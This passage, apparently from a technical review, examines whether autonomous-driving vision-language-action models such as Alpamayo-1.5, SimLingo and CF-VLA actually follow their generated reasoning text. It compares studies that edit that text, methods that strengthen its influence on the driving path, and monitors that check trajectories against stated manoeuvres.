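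NVIDIA has released scripts that apply RL to the first Alpamayo model with rewards of the user's choice, which makes a cleaner experiment possible. Researchers could train two copies from the same weights, one with a reward for agreement between reasoning and actions and one without, then apply the same five edits to both.

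## Alpamayo 1.5: tests that give different answers

Much of the research on whether driving models follow their own reasoning uses NVIDIA's Alpamayo models. *Drive the Thoughts* gives some of the reasons: NVIDIA has released the weights, Alpamayo-1.5 runs in the company's AlpaSim simulator, and its text follows a known list of driving decisions. When Manalu and colleagues contradicted that text, the path moved 14 to 19% as far as it did when they blanked the cameras. Of three other studies of the same model, one found that the text had no measurable influence on the path, another found that the text affected the car's forward motion less than any other input did, and the third called the text strongly causal.

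### Five incompatible texts for one scene

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) used a single nuScenes scene in which the car accelerates straight through a green light. They replaced the model's reasoning with five texts in turn. One warned of a pedestrian approaching the crossing, one called for emergency braking at a red light, and the others told the car to accelerate through, turn left or turn right. If the model followed its text, the five paths would diverge. They then repeated the test with the camera images, the ego history or both hidden, and did the same with OpenREAD, another driving model.

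| Inputs available besides the inserted text | Effect on Alpamayo-1.5 | Effect on OpenREAD |
|---|---|---|
| Images and ego history | None | None |
| Images | None | None |
| Ego history | None | Some |
| Neither | None | Good |

These verbal grades come from the paper's appendix, which gives no distances for the paths. Alpamayo-1.5's path also stayed close to the human driver's when only the reasoning was hidden. Chembu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is "functionally decorative".

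The plots can rule out obedience, but a weak response is much harder to see. A car at 8 m/s covers 24 m in three seconds at constant speed but only 8 m if it brakes at 4 m/s², which would be an obvious difference. On a straight road, slight braking shortens the path without changing its direction, so a path that is 40 cm shorter looks almost identical.

Text in the prompt did change many of the predicted paths. In 1,000 cases, Chembu and colleagues described a hypothetical change to the scene, such as a pedestrian stepping onto the crossing, and asked for a new path. Alpamayo-1.5's path stayed essentially the same in 34.0% of cases and moved meaningfully in the right direction in 16.8%. But the prompts ask for waypoints in JSON, a text format, so these paths may have come from the language model instead of the action expert.

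The benchmark also compares 13 models' accuracy on causal questions about driving scenes with the accuracy of their predicted paths, and finds almost no correlation (−0.1 in the main text, about zero in the appendix). With so few models, the −0.1 is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. Comparing models also cannot show whether any one model's generated text affects its path.

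### Detecting an obstacle and braking for it

Alpamayo-1.5 often mentions a stationary obstacle in its reasoning and still plans a path through it. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* considers three possible causes. The model may not represent the obstacle internally, or its action expert may be unable to generate a braking path. The third possibility is that the model can do both, but its representation of the obstacle has too little influence on the path.

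To test whether the model represents obstacles, the researchers built pairs of scenes in the CARLA simulator that were identical except for an obstacle 8 to 30 m ahead. A linear classifier reading the model's internal visual representation told the two versions apart almost perfectly, scoring 0.998 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet 58.1% of the planned paths crossed the ground the obstacle occupied. The paper acknowledges that the classifier shows that information about the obstacle is present, but not that the model uses it.

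To test whether the action expert can brake, the researchers gave it the obstacle's exact position as a constraint while it generated the path. Without any change to the weights, the share of paths that hit the obstacle fell to 14.5%. In all the remaining collisions, the obstacle was at 8 m, which sometimes left no room to stop. The action expert can therefore brake safely, and it fails mainly because the obstacle influences it too little.

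The researchers then used 120 recorded drives to measure each input's influence. They removed or replaced one input at a time, sampled six paths, and measured how far the average path moved. Removing the ego history moved the average path roughly ten times as far along the road as blanking the cameras did. Swapping the reasoning had the smallest effect, though the paper shows this only in a chart. The images had much more relative influence on steering than on position along the road.

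A comparison on 273 other recorded moments is less persuasive. The planned distance correlated with the car's speed (0.645) but hardly at all with the distance to an object ahead (0.009). Most of the objects, however, were parked at the kerb and did not require braking, so even a perfect planner's distance should have depended little on them.

In another test, the researchers placed a stopped vehicle 8 m away and turned it from facing along the lane to standing across it. The share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance increased by 0.41 m. The researchers treat this as supporting evidence only, because turning the vehicle also changes the images. The turn may also leave more room in front of the stopped vehicle. If the 8 m is measured to its centre, turning a car 4.7 m long and 1.9 m wide moves its near side 1.4 m further away.

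Alpamayo-1.5 responds to obstacles to some extent. In 24 closed-loop scenes where a car ahead stopped and only braking could avoid a collision, it slowed by about 2 m/s but hit the car in 13 of them.

### Telling the car to stop on an empty road

*VLADriveBench* measures how often the text and action agree, and how changing the text affects the action. To measure agreement, it gives the text and the action one or more of the labels "accelerate", "maintain" and "decelerate", and counts a match if they share a label. Suppose the car is travelling at 3 m/s and the text reads "slow down", which is labelled "decelerate". A target speed of 2.9 m/s matches the text because it is labelled both "maintain" and "decelerate", but 3.1 m/s does not because it is labelled "maintain" and "accelerate".

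A difference of 0.2 m/s can therefore determine the score. This matters for the Alpamayo models, which tend to slow down early and then crawl towards an obstacle while the action stated in their text is still braking. With a stopped car 10 to 20 m ahead, Alpamayo-1.5's text and action agreed 13% of the time, Alpamayo-R1's 64% and ORION's 92%. Across all scenarios and distances, ORION's agreement ranged from 74% to 100%.

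The ranking changed when the researchers replaced the text. ORION's path did not depend on what the text meant, whereas the Alpamayo models' plans shifted toward what the inserted text described. The table gives the average change in the distance the Alpamayo models planned to cover in the next two seconds on an empty urban road.

| Inserted text | Alpamayo-1.5 | Alpamayo-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for a stationary car | −0.391 m | −0.066 m |
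| Stop for a pedestrian | −0.346 m | −0.043 m |
| Accelerate, the road is clear | +0.083 m | +0.051 m |

By these averages, R1's effects are 1.6 to 8 times weaker, a wider range than the paper's three to five. The paper reports no test with paraphrased or shuffled text for either Alpamayo model. Still, the opposite responses to "stop" and "accelerate" are good evidence that the text's meaning affects the driving actions.

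"Strongly causal" describes the effect's consistency more than its size. A plan that covers 0.39 m less over two seconds corresponds to about 0.2 m/s² of extra braking. A car that obeyed "stop" by braking at 4 m/s² from 8 m/s would cover 8 m less in that time.

Small changes can accumulate, however. When the researchers inserted the text about a stationary car at every step of a closed-loop drive, the car had covered 20.1 m less than usual after 5.9 seconds. A constant 0.2 m/s² of extra braking would account for only 3.4 m. The ego history may explain the rest, because once the text has slowed the car a little, the next step's history includes that slower motion, which the model tends to continue. The instruction to accelerate had no clear effect in the same test.

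The inserted text had more effect when the obstacle was less prominent in the images. The researchers put an obstacle on the simulated road and inserted text telling the car that the road was clear and it should accelerate. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four. The text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane.

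Without the inserted text, Alpamayo-1.5 stopped for the obstacle every time, but *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* reported collisions. The results are not directly comparable because the studies used different scenes and the closed-loop collisions with stopped cars came from another simulator.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Scenes | Inserted text | Measure | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manalu and colleagues | 349 events in the model's native format | Decisions checked to differ from the original | Distance moved, minus the effect of a paraphrase | 3 seeds |
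| *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* | 120 recorded drives | Reasoning swapped between drives | Shift of the average path along and across the road | 6 paths per drive |
| *VLADriveBench* | Empty simulated roads | "Stop" or "accelerate" | Change in forward distance | 7 seeds, 38 steps each on the urban road |
| Chembu and colleagues | 1 nuScenes scene | Five incompatible behaviours | Appearance of the plotted paths | Not stated |

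The moderate effect and the "strong" one are closer in size than the labels suggest. Manalu and colleagues' changes of meaning moved the end of a 6.4-second path 1.6 to 2.1 m further than a paraphrase did. If the text changes the car's acceleration by a constant amount, the shift grows with the square of time. At two seconds, theirs would be

$$\left(\frac{2}{6.4}\right)^2 \times 1.6 \text{ to } 2.1 \text{ m} \approx 0.16 \text{ to } 0.21 \text{ m}$$

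The text about stopping in *VLADriveBench* had about twice that effect. *VLADriveBench* says its figures are likely too high, because simulated images are unfamiliar to Alpamayo-1.5 and probably weaken the influence of its vision. "Stop" on an empty road is also a stronger contradiction than "nudge left" in place of "nudge right".

The very small influence of the text in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* is also compatible with a moderate effect. If the text moves the path 14 to 19% as far as blanking the cameras does, and removing the ego history has ten times the effect of blanking the cameras, then the text has only about 1.5 to 2% of the effect of the ego history, which would be barely visible on a chart of all the inputs. The comparison is rough because Manalu and colleagues measured movement in every direction.

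The method of swapping text may have reduced the measured effect further. Manalu and colleagues report checking that the replacement text states a different decision, whereas *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* does not mention such a check. If both the original and the replacement read "keep lane", there is no reason for the path to change. Averaging six paths before measuring the shift can also hide movement. If the new text moves three paths forward by a metre and three back by a metre, the average path does not change.

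Chembu and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with the others. With all inputs available, a moderate effect would move the path by about 0.4 m after three seconds, which a viewer could easily miss on a plot. But hiding the images and ego history should have made the text more influential. *VLADriveBench* found that text mattered more when the visual evidence was weaker, and OpenREAD's paths spread out when its images were hidden. Alpamayo-1.5's paths stayed close together even when the inserted text was almost the only input left.

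Unfamiliar data does not easily explain this. Alpamayo-1.5 was not developed for nuScenes, and Chembu and colleagues gave it images half a second apart, but weaker vision should again have increased the text's influence. The model may, however, have been so far outside its training conditions that it generated a default path regardless of the text.

The inserted text may also never have reached the action expert. The expert reads stored keys and values, so an experimenter has to recompute them after changing the words. *VLADriveBench* describes doing this, and both its researchers and Manalu and colleagues checked their procedures by reinserting the model's own text. The path would stay the same in that check even if edits never reached the expert, but the effects they measured with other texts show that their edits did reach it. Chembu and colleagues do not explain how they inserted the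 text in the probe or whether the paths came from the action expert. OpenREAD responded to the inserted text, so insertion worked for that model, but it may not have worked for Alpamayo-1.5.

### Is the text written in parallel with the trajectory?

Chembu and colleagues conclude from the probe that current driving models produce language "in parallel with, rather than upstream of," the trajectory. This is wrong as a description of Alpamayo-1.5's architecture, because the action expert has access to the finished reasoning, as *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* describes.

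The claim could still describe how the trained model behaves, because a route from the text to the path can carry very little information. Chembu and colleagues report a possible reason for this. On three of their four levels of causal questions, the activity in the model's last ten layers varied along only 1.4 to 3.7 effective directions, compared with 43 to 58 in the model it was built from. If those layers represent different sentences almost identically, they give the expert little information about the text's content. However, the expert also reads the earlier layers, and the measurement used questions about scenes rather than the reasoning the model generates before driving.

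Evidence from the other studies suggests that the reasoning text has a weak effect on the driving path, rather than none. Manalu and colleagues' edits changed the path more than paraphrases did, and the texts in *VLADriveBench* shifted it in the direction they stated. The main text of Chembu and colleagues' paper limits the probe's conclusion to the tested models and the one scene, which is more defensible than the general claim in the appendix.

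Repeating the masking probe with *VLADriveBench*'s insertion method would help decide between these readings. Researchers could run it on the original nuScenes scene and on several hundred scenes in Alpamayo-1.5's native format, using the same five texts and a paraphrase. They would keep the starting noise fixed, check that the stored keys and values for the text had changed, and measure how far each path moved in the direction its text stated.

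If the expert ignores the text, the paths will stay together even when the cameras and ego history are hidden. If the text has a weak influence, "brake" should shorten the path by a few tens of centimetres with the cameras on, and by more with them off. If the paths also spread out on the original nuScenes scene, the earlier result probably came from how the text was inserted.

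## Methods that try to make the action follow the words

Edits to Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning usually move its path by well under a metre in the first two or three seconds, far less than the difference between driving on and stopping. To make the reasoning affect the path more, developers can change the training data, have the model state its plan in a form closer to a trajectory, or strengthen the text's influence while the model generates the trajectory. Software can also compare the finished trajectory with the text and, if they disagree, raise an alarm or pick a different trajectory.

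### Several instructions for one scene

SimLingo, a model from Wayve and the University of Tübingen, drives in the CARLA simulator using one front camera. By default, it is a reason-then-act model that writes a commentary on what the car should do and why, then predicts all its waypoints in one further pass with the commentary as part of the input.

Renz and colleagues wanted the model's actions to respond to language, but saw a problem with the usual training data, in which instructions are written afterwards to describe what an expert driver did. The images alone usually predict that action, so a network can do well without using the instruction, as with the robot arms in the first section.

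Action dreaming gives the same scene several instructions, each with its own trajectory. Software takes a saved moment of simulated driving and computes other things the car could have done, such as braking, changing lane, aiming for a random speed of up to 35 m/s, or driving into a traffic cone. A simple model of the car's motion produces each trajectory, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. No car drives these paths, so the dataset can include dangerous ones.

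Suppose the same image appears half the time with "move one lane to the left" and half the time with "move one lane to the right", and each lane is 3.5 m wide. A network that ignores the words has to predict the same path both times. If that path ends anywhere between the two targets, it misses the correct one by 3.5 m on average. A network that reads the words can reduce this error to zero. Writing $\ell$ for the instruction and $s$ for the rest of the input,

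$$I(a; \ell \mid s) = 1 \text{ bit}$$

The parked van in the first section left the same uncertainty by chance, whereas action dreaming creates it deliberately.

Dreamed trajectories make up half of the training samples. In half of those, a flag is on and the model has to carry out any instruction, even an unsafe one. In the other half, the flag is off and the model has to reject unsafe instructions.

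Renz and colleagues tested the model in a simulated town that they had excluded from the dreaming data. The baseline had learned only CARLA's navigation commands.

| Instruction | Success without dreaming data | Success with dreaming data |
|---|---|---|
| Go faster | 56.45% | 92.45% |
| Go slower | 22.58% | 84.91% |
| Reach a given speed | 19.35% | 86.79% |
| Change lane | 3.23% | 83.02% |
| Drive towards an object | 20.97% | 58.49% |
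| Average | 24.52% | 81.13% |

(The running text of the paper gives the averages as 28.22% and 72.96%, but those in the table match its rows.)

The baseline's 56% for "go faster" probably includes many scenes where the car would have sped up anyway. Lane changes are better evidence because a car rarely leaves its lane without a visible reason. But the success criterion is lenient. According to the supplement by Renz and colleagues, a lane change counts if the path ends closer to the dreamed endpoint than to the expert's, so moving just over halfway is enough.

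This is good evidence that the planned path depends causally on the instruction, but carrying out the instruction is harder. In *SafeDriveVLA*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested SimLingo in closed loop on roads with no traffic and only green lights, where it should have followed every instruction. It completed none of the lane changes. This may be because completing a lane change requires the model to keep planning the manoeuvre after the car has started to move sideways, whereas the open-loop test scores a single plan.

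### Why following instructions does not settle the question

SimLingo takes instructions as input and generates commentary, but only the instructions are paired with several trajectories per scene. Each scene in the commentary data has one commentary, which always matches the trajectory the expert drove, so the network can still predict the action from the images without using the commentary. As with LINGO-2, the model's ability to follow a passenger's instructions makes it plausible that its own text also affects its actions, but doesn't prove it.

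The training might even discourage SimLingo from acting on edited commentary. With the flag off, the model learns to disregard instructions that are unsafe in the scene. If an experimenter replaced its commentary at a red light with "increase your speed", the model might disregard that too. Renz and colleagues did not report trying this kind of edit.

Renz and colleagues compared driving with and without the commentary on 220 short routes. The driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for infractions, was 85.07 with the commentary and 84.41 without it. The share of routes completed without an infraction was 67.27% with the commentary and 64.84% without it. This last difference is about five routes, or 1.3 standard errors if each figure comes from three training runs, and Renz and colleagues do not consider it statistically significant. They suggest that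 the commentary may need training data designed for it.

Leaving the dreaming data out of training had almost exactly the same effect, lowering the scores to 84.41 and 64.85%. This may be a coincidence, or the same runs may appear in both comparisons. Either way, neither the commentary nor the dreaming clearly improved the driving.

SimLingo's commentary labels give the true cause of the expert driver's speed, which labels written by people or GPT models may not. The expert is a program whose speed rule identifies the object that limits the car's speed, such as a slow van or a red light, and the label names that object. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) applies the same idea more broadly, deriving its reasoning labels from the internal record of the rule-based planner that produced the trajectory. It describes such reasoning as "action-bearing by construction". That is true of the planner, but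 a network that imitates both the planner's reasons and its trajectories can still compute the trajectories without using the reasons.

Action dreaming could also train the model to follow its own commentary. Training would pair the same scene with "slow down for the pedestrian" and a braking trajectory, and with "keep your speed" and a constant-speed trajectory. Each sentence would appear where the model normally writes its commentary, so the model would have to use the commentary to predict the trajectory. It would also learn to follow incorrect commentary, even when that meant not slowing down for a pedestrian.

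### Revising the plan before driving it

*Counterfactual VLA* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents CF-VLA, a model similar in size and design to Alpamayo-R1 that can check its plan in words before it produces a trajectory. It first writes a list of meta-actions with start and end times covering the next 6.4 seconds, such as "0.0s–0.9s: Keep Speed" and "0.9s–6.4s: Accelerate". If it then writes "Thinking:", it explains what is wrong with the list and writes a corrected one. If it writes "Action:" instead, it goes straight to the trajectory. In one example, the first list is unsafe because a pedestrian is crossing, and the corrected list has the car slow down and wait.

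To find training examples, Peng and colleagues ran an earlier version of the model twice on each scene, once with the meta-actions it generated and once with the true ones, derived from the recorded drive by a rule. They kept scenes where the model's own meta-actions led to an error of more than half a metre and the true ones led to a smaller error. They then used a larger model to explain why the model's own meta-actions were worse, with instructions not to reveal that it had been given the true ones.

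The table gives average displacement errors in metres over six sampled trajectories, for models without route information.

| Model | Best of six | Average of six |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-actions, no revision | 0.841 | 1.622 |
| Same model, given the true meta-actions | 0.483 | 0.997 |
| Meta-actions, further training on the selected scenes | 0.791 | 1.504 |
| CF-VLA, revises when it chooses to | 0.765 | 1.561 |
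| CF-VLA, prevented from revising | 0.790 | 1.489 |
| CF-VLA, made to revise every time | 0.932 | 2.114 |

The reasoning edit in the second row, which uses the true meta-actions, reduced the best-of-six error by 43%. The results for most edits in earlier sections give only how far the path moved. Here, the fall in error shows that the path moved towards the manoeuvre in the new text. This is strong evidence that the trajectory depends causally on the meta-actions. Because the true meta-actions fit the scene, the result doesn't show whether the model would follow meta-actions that contradict the images.

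The evidence for the revision itself is weaker. CF-VLA's best-of-six error is 9% lower than that of the model without revision. (The headline 17.6% improvement is over a model that writes no meta-actions.) But about two thirds of the 9% gain remains when CF-VLA cannot revise, and a model trained on the same selected scenes without any reasoning did about as well. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from extra training on hard scenes. Revising made the best trajectory slightly better and the average one slightly worse, which suggests that it adds variety as well as corrections.

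In open-loop tests on NVIDIA's own data, CF-VLA revised its plan in only 15% of scenes. Across all scenes, the overlap between its meta-actions and the true ones rose from 0.915 to 0.921. If the scenes without a revision contributed nothing, the gain averaged about 0.04 per revised scene. The collision rate was 1.91%, compared with 2.24% without revision and 2.44% for the trajectory-only model.

When Peng and colleagues forced the model to revise every plan, the overlap fell from 0.913 to 0.857 and the trajectories also got worse. The revisions damaged adequate plans, and the trajectories probably followed the revised versions. When trajectories depend on revisions, bad corrections can worsen them just as good ones can improve them.

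CF-VLA thus makes the driving action depend on a short statement of what the car will do. To test separately whether the explanation between the two lists affects the second list, an experimenter could change "a pedestrian is crossing" to "the road is clear" in that explanation and check whether the second list still has the car wait.

### Turning the influence of the text up or down

Alpamayo-1.5's action expert turns noise into a trajectory in ten steps, each following a predicted direction. Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, compute that direction twice at every step, once with the reasoning in the expert's input and once with only the reasoning removed. They then combine the two:

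$$v = v_{\text{without}} + w\,(v_{\text{with}} - v_{\text{without}})$$

With $w = 0$ the text has no influence, and $w = 1$ gives the original model's prediction. Suppose that for one acceleration value the direction is −1 without the text and −3 with it, because the text reads "yield". A weight of 0.5 gives −2, and a weight of 2 gives −5, which is a stronger push towards braking than the prediction with or without the text.

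This technique, called classifier-free guidance, doesn't change the model's weights. If training didn't make the expert depend on the reasoning, the two directions are the same and $w$ has no effect. The technique compares text with no text, so a larger $w$ amplifies everything the text contributes, including any information about the images in its stored keys and values. Comparing the directions under "yield" and "keep speed" would better isolate the effect of the text's meaning.

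Seo and Joa tested several weights in AlpaSim. The open-loop score combines distances from the recorded drive at three and five seconds, and lower is better. The car passes a closed-loop scene if it doesn't leave the road or cause a collision.

| Weight on the reasoning | Open-loop cost | Scenes passed, of 300 | Collisions at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.132 | 243 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 1.050 | 254 | 10 |
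| 1 (original model) | 1.170 | 252 | 13 |
| Chosen at each step | 0.977 | 262 | 7 |

Removing the text slightly improved the open-loop score but led to more collisions in closed loop. The closed-loop result complements the ablations of EMMA and Alpamayo-R1, which compared separately trained models. Here the same trained model was tested with and without text, so the extra collisions can't come from losing supervision during training. They suggest that the text helps while the car is driving, although the model may also drive worse without text because such inputs were rare in training. With one drive per scene, the difference between 243 and 252 passes is about one standard error.

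Raising the weight above 1 lowered Alpamayo-1.5's driving score. The test used 358 frames from Waymo's end-to-end driving benchmark, where human raters had scored possible trajectories. The model scored 8.24 at weights of 0.75 and 1, 8.17 at 1.25, 8.12 at 1.5 and 7.97 at 2. It also scored lower at a weight of 0.25, with 8.14. Weights above 1 push the expert beyond anything it predicted in training, so the decline doesn't prove that the text was bad.

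The best results came from a controller that chooses a weight at each step. To train it, Seo and Joa fixed the starting noise, tried every allowed weight for one step, completed each trajectory and scored it against the recorded drive. Small networks then learned to predict the best-scoring weight without access to the recording. In one scene, the text called for a change into a lane that did not exist. The original model followed the text and left the recorded path, while the controller reduced the weight and stayed close to the path.

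The adaptive version passed ten more scenes than the original, a difference of a little over one standard error if the drives are treated as independent. It also scored 8.30 on the Waymo frames, compared with 8.24 for the original. On the benchmark's hidden test set it scored 8.135, ahead of DriveMA's 8.079, but Seo and Joa list no hidden-test score for Alpamayo-1.5 without guidance, so that lead could come partly from the underlying model.

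### Checking the trajectory against the text

*Drive the Thoughts* checks the driving model's output without changing the model. The researchers collected 150 pairs of text and trajectory from Alpamayo-1.5 in AlpaSim. They checked each text by hand before comparing it with its trajectory, because a trajectory that contradicts a bad instruction may be better than the instruction. They called a text reliable if the images supported its claims, the manoeuvre was safe, and the reasons justified it.

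A third of the texts were unreliable, mostly because they described something the images did not support. Texts were reliable more often for following another vehicle (40 of 52) than for lane changes (16 of 42). For 26 of the 100 reliable texts, the trajectory did not match the stated manoeuvre.

That is a much better rate of agreement than the 71 of 155 that Manalu and colleagues found for left and right manoeuvres. The mix of manoeuvres may explain part of the difference, but it also matters whether movement is measured relative to the lane. In one pair, the text reads "nudge left" and the path ends 6.58 m to the right of the car's initial heading. The road bends right, and relative to the lane the car moves from 0.96 m right of the centre to 0.54 m left of it. The car did what the text described, but a test based on the path's endpoint would count this as a contradiction.

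The researchers compared three automatic monitors. The simplest matches phrases in the text to labels computed from the trajectory, and approximates the rule NVIDIA used to reward agreement in Alpamayo-R1. It found 9 of the 26 contradictions and wrongly flagged 13 of the 74 consistent pairs. If NVIDIA's rule makes similar errors, its reward was a noisy measure of agreement. The second monitor gives a language model the text and the waypoints. The third also gives it the car's position relative to the lane, and with the best language model it found 21 contradictions and wrongly flagged 4 consistent pairs.

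Speed is a problem for such a monitor because Alpamayo-1.5 produces a new plan every tenth of a second. One accurate language model took 3.75 seconds per check, during which a car at 10 m/s covers 37.5 m. A model that returns only a score took 0.10 seconds but wrongly flagged 22 pairs. The alarms never affected the driving, so the study can't show whether acting on them would make the car safer.

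A monitor of this kind only detects disagreement and leaves the text's influence on the trajectory unchanged.

In *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model that controls a simulated robot arm writes a short plan, such as "pick up the soup", and then samples several action sequences. A simulator predicts where each sequence would lead, and a vision-language model selects the one whose outcome best fits the plan. The method raised task success by 8% on familiar tasks and outperformed earlier methods by up to 15% on tasks that combine learned skills in new ways.

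The selection leaves the underlying model unchanged but makes the executed action depend on the text. If someone changed "soup" to "butter", the checker would look for a different outcome. It can only choose among actions that the model already produces, however. If a fraction $p$ of samples fit the plan, the chance that at least one of $K$ does is

$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

With $p = 0.1$ and ten samples, this is 65%. If the model never reaches for the butter, sampling more sequences won't help.

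This is easier for the robot arm than for a car for two reasons. Wu and colleagues could run copies of the simulator to see the outcome of each action, whereas a car would have to predict how other drivers react. Their model's written plans were also correct on every familiar task, and most failures occurred in carrying them out. A third of Alpamayo-1.5's texts were unreliable, so the same method would sometimes search for the trajectory that best performs the wrong manoeuvre.

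### Obeying a mistaken text

The main objection to all methods that tie actions to words is that the car also acts on its text when the text is wrong. Model B in the first section failed to brake whenever its text left out a pedestrian. In *VLADriveBench*, inserting text into Alpamayo-1.5 that said the road was clear caused simulated collisions.

Whether following the text makes driving safer or more dangerous overall depends on whether the text or the trajectory is right more often in scenes where the two would otherwise disagree. *Drive the Thoughts* contains some relevant evidence, although the paper does not use it for this purpose. Of the 150 texts, 50 were unreliable, but only 7 proposed an unsafe manoeuvre. Most of the others gave a wrong reason for a safe manoeuvre. By the same standard, 17 of the 150 trajectories were unsafe. Of the 9 unsafe trajectories paired with reliable text,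 7 contradicted that text.

In this sample, the stated manoeuvres were safer than the driven ones. Following the text exactly might still not have prevented the ten hazards, because "keep lane" leaves the speed open, and two trajectories were unsafe even though they matched a reliable text. The researchers also chose the scenes for variety, and one person labelled most of them. Even so, the figures are evidence against the assumption that the images always lead to a better action than the words.

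Another approach is to train the model to recognise when it should not obey. Xie and colleagues tested this for instructions from outside the model. They point out that a fair evaluation needs both dangerous and harmless instructions, because a model that ignores every instruction looks safe on the dangerous ones, and a model that follows every instruction looks good on the harmless ones. Their model, SafeDriveVLA, writes one of three labels before its action. "Strict" means that it will carry out the instruction at once, "cautious" that it will yield to hazards first, and "fallback" that it will override the instruction. A separate network helps it choose by predicting what would happen if the car simply obeyed.

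On 150 routes with unsafe instructions, SafeDriveVLA had 38 collisions, compared with 60 for the best version of SimLingo. It was also better at following safe instructions, so it did not reduce collisions by ignoring language. Still, 38 collisions are a lot. The label is also generated text, so if the model writes "strict" when it should write "fallback", an action that follows the label will be dangerous.

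Seo and Joa's controller works similarly but by degrees, giving the text less weight when following it would probably lead to a worse trajectory. This may be better for a passenger, but it makes the text harder to interpret. If the controller reduced the weight of "change lane to the left" to zero, that sentence wouldn't explain what the car did next, so an investigator would need a log of the weights as well as the text.

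If the car's actions reliably follow its generated text, a mistake in the text gives warning of a mistake in the driving. A monitor that finds "keep speed" in the text and a pedestrian in the image can then intervene before the car reaches the crossing. This requires a reliable way to compare sentences with images, which doesn't yet exist. Seo and Joa cite a recent competition in which the best system for locating hallucinations achieved an overlap of only 0.51 with the correct answers.

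A car can also have a safeguard that works independently of the text, such as the obstacle constraint that *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* adds to Alpamayo-1.5's action expert. Older driving software had a rule-based planner that checked navigation commands against the traffic lights and pedestrians around the car. With a similar check, the text could determine whether the car passes a parked van or waits behind it, while the safeguard blocked any path that would hit someone. When the safeguard intervened, the written reason would no longer explain the car's action, but the log could record the intervention.
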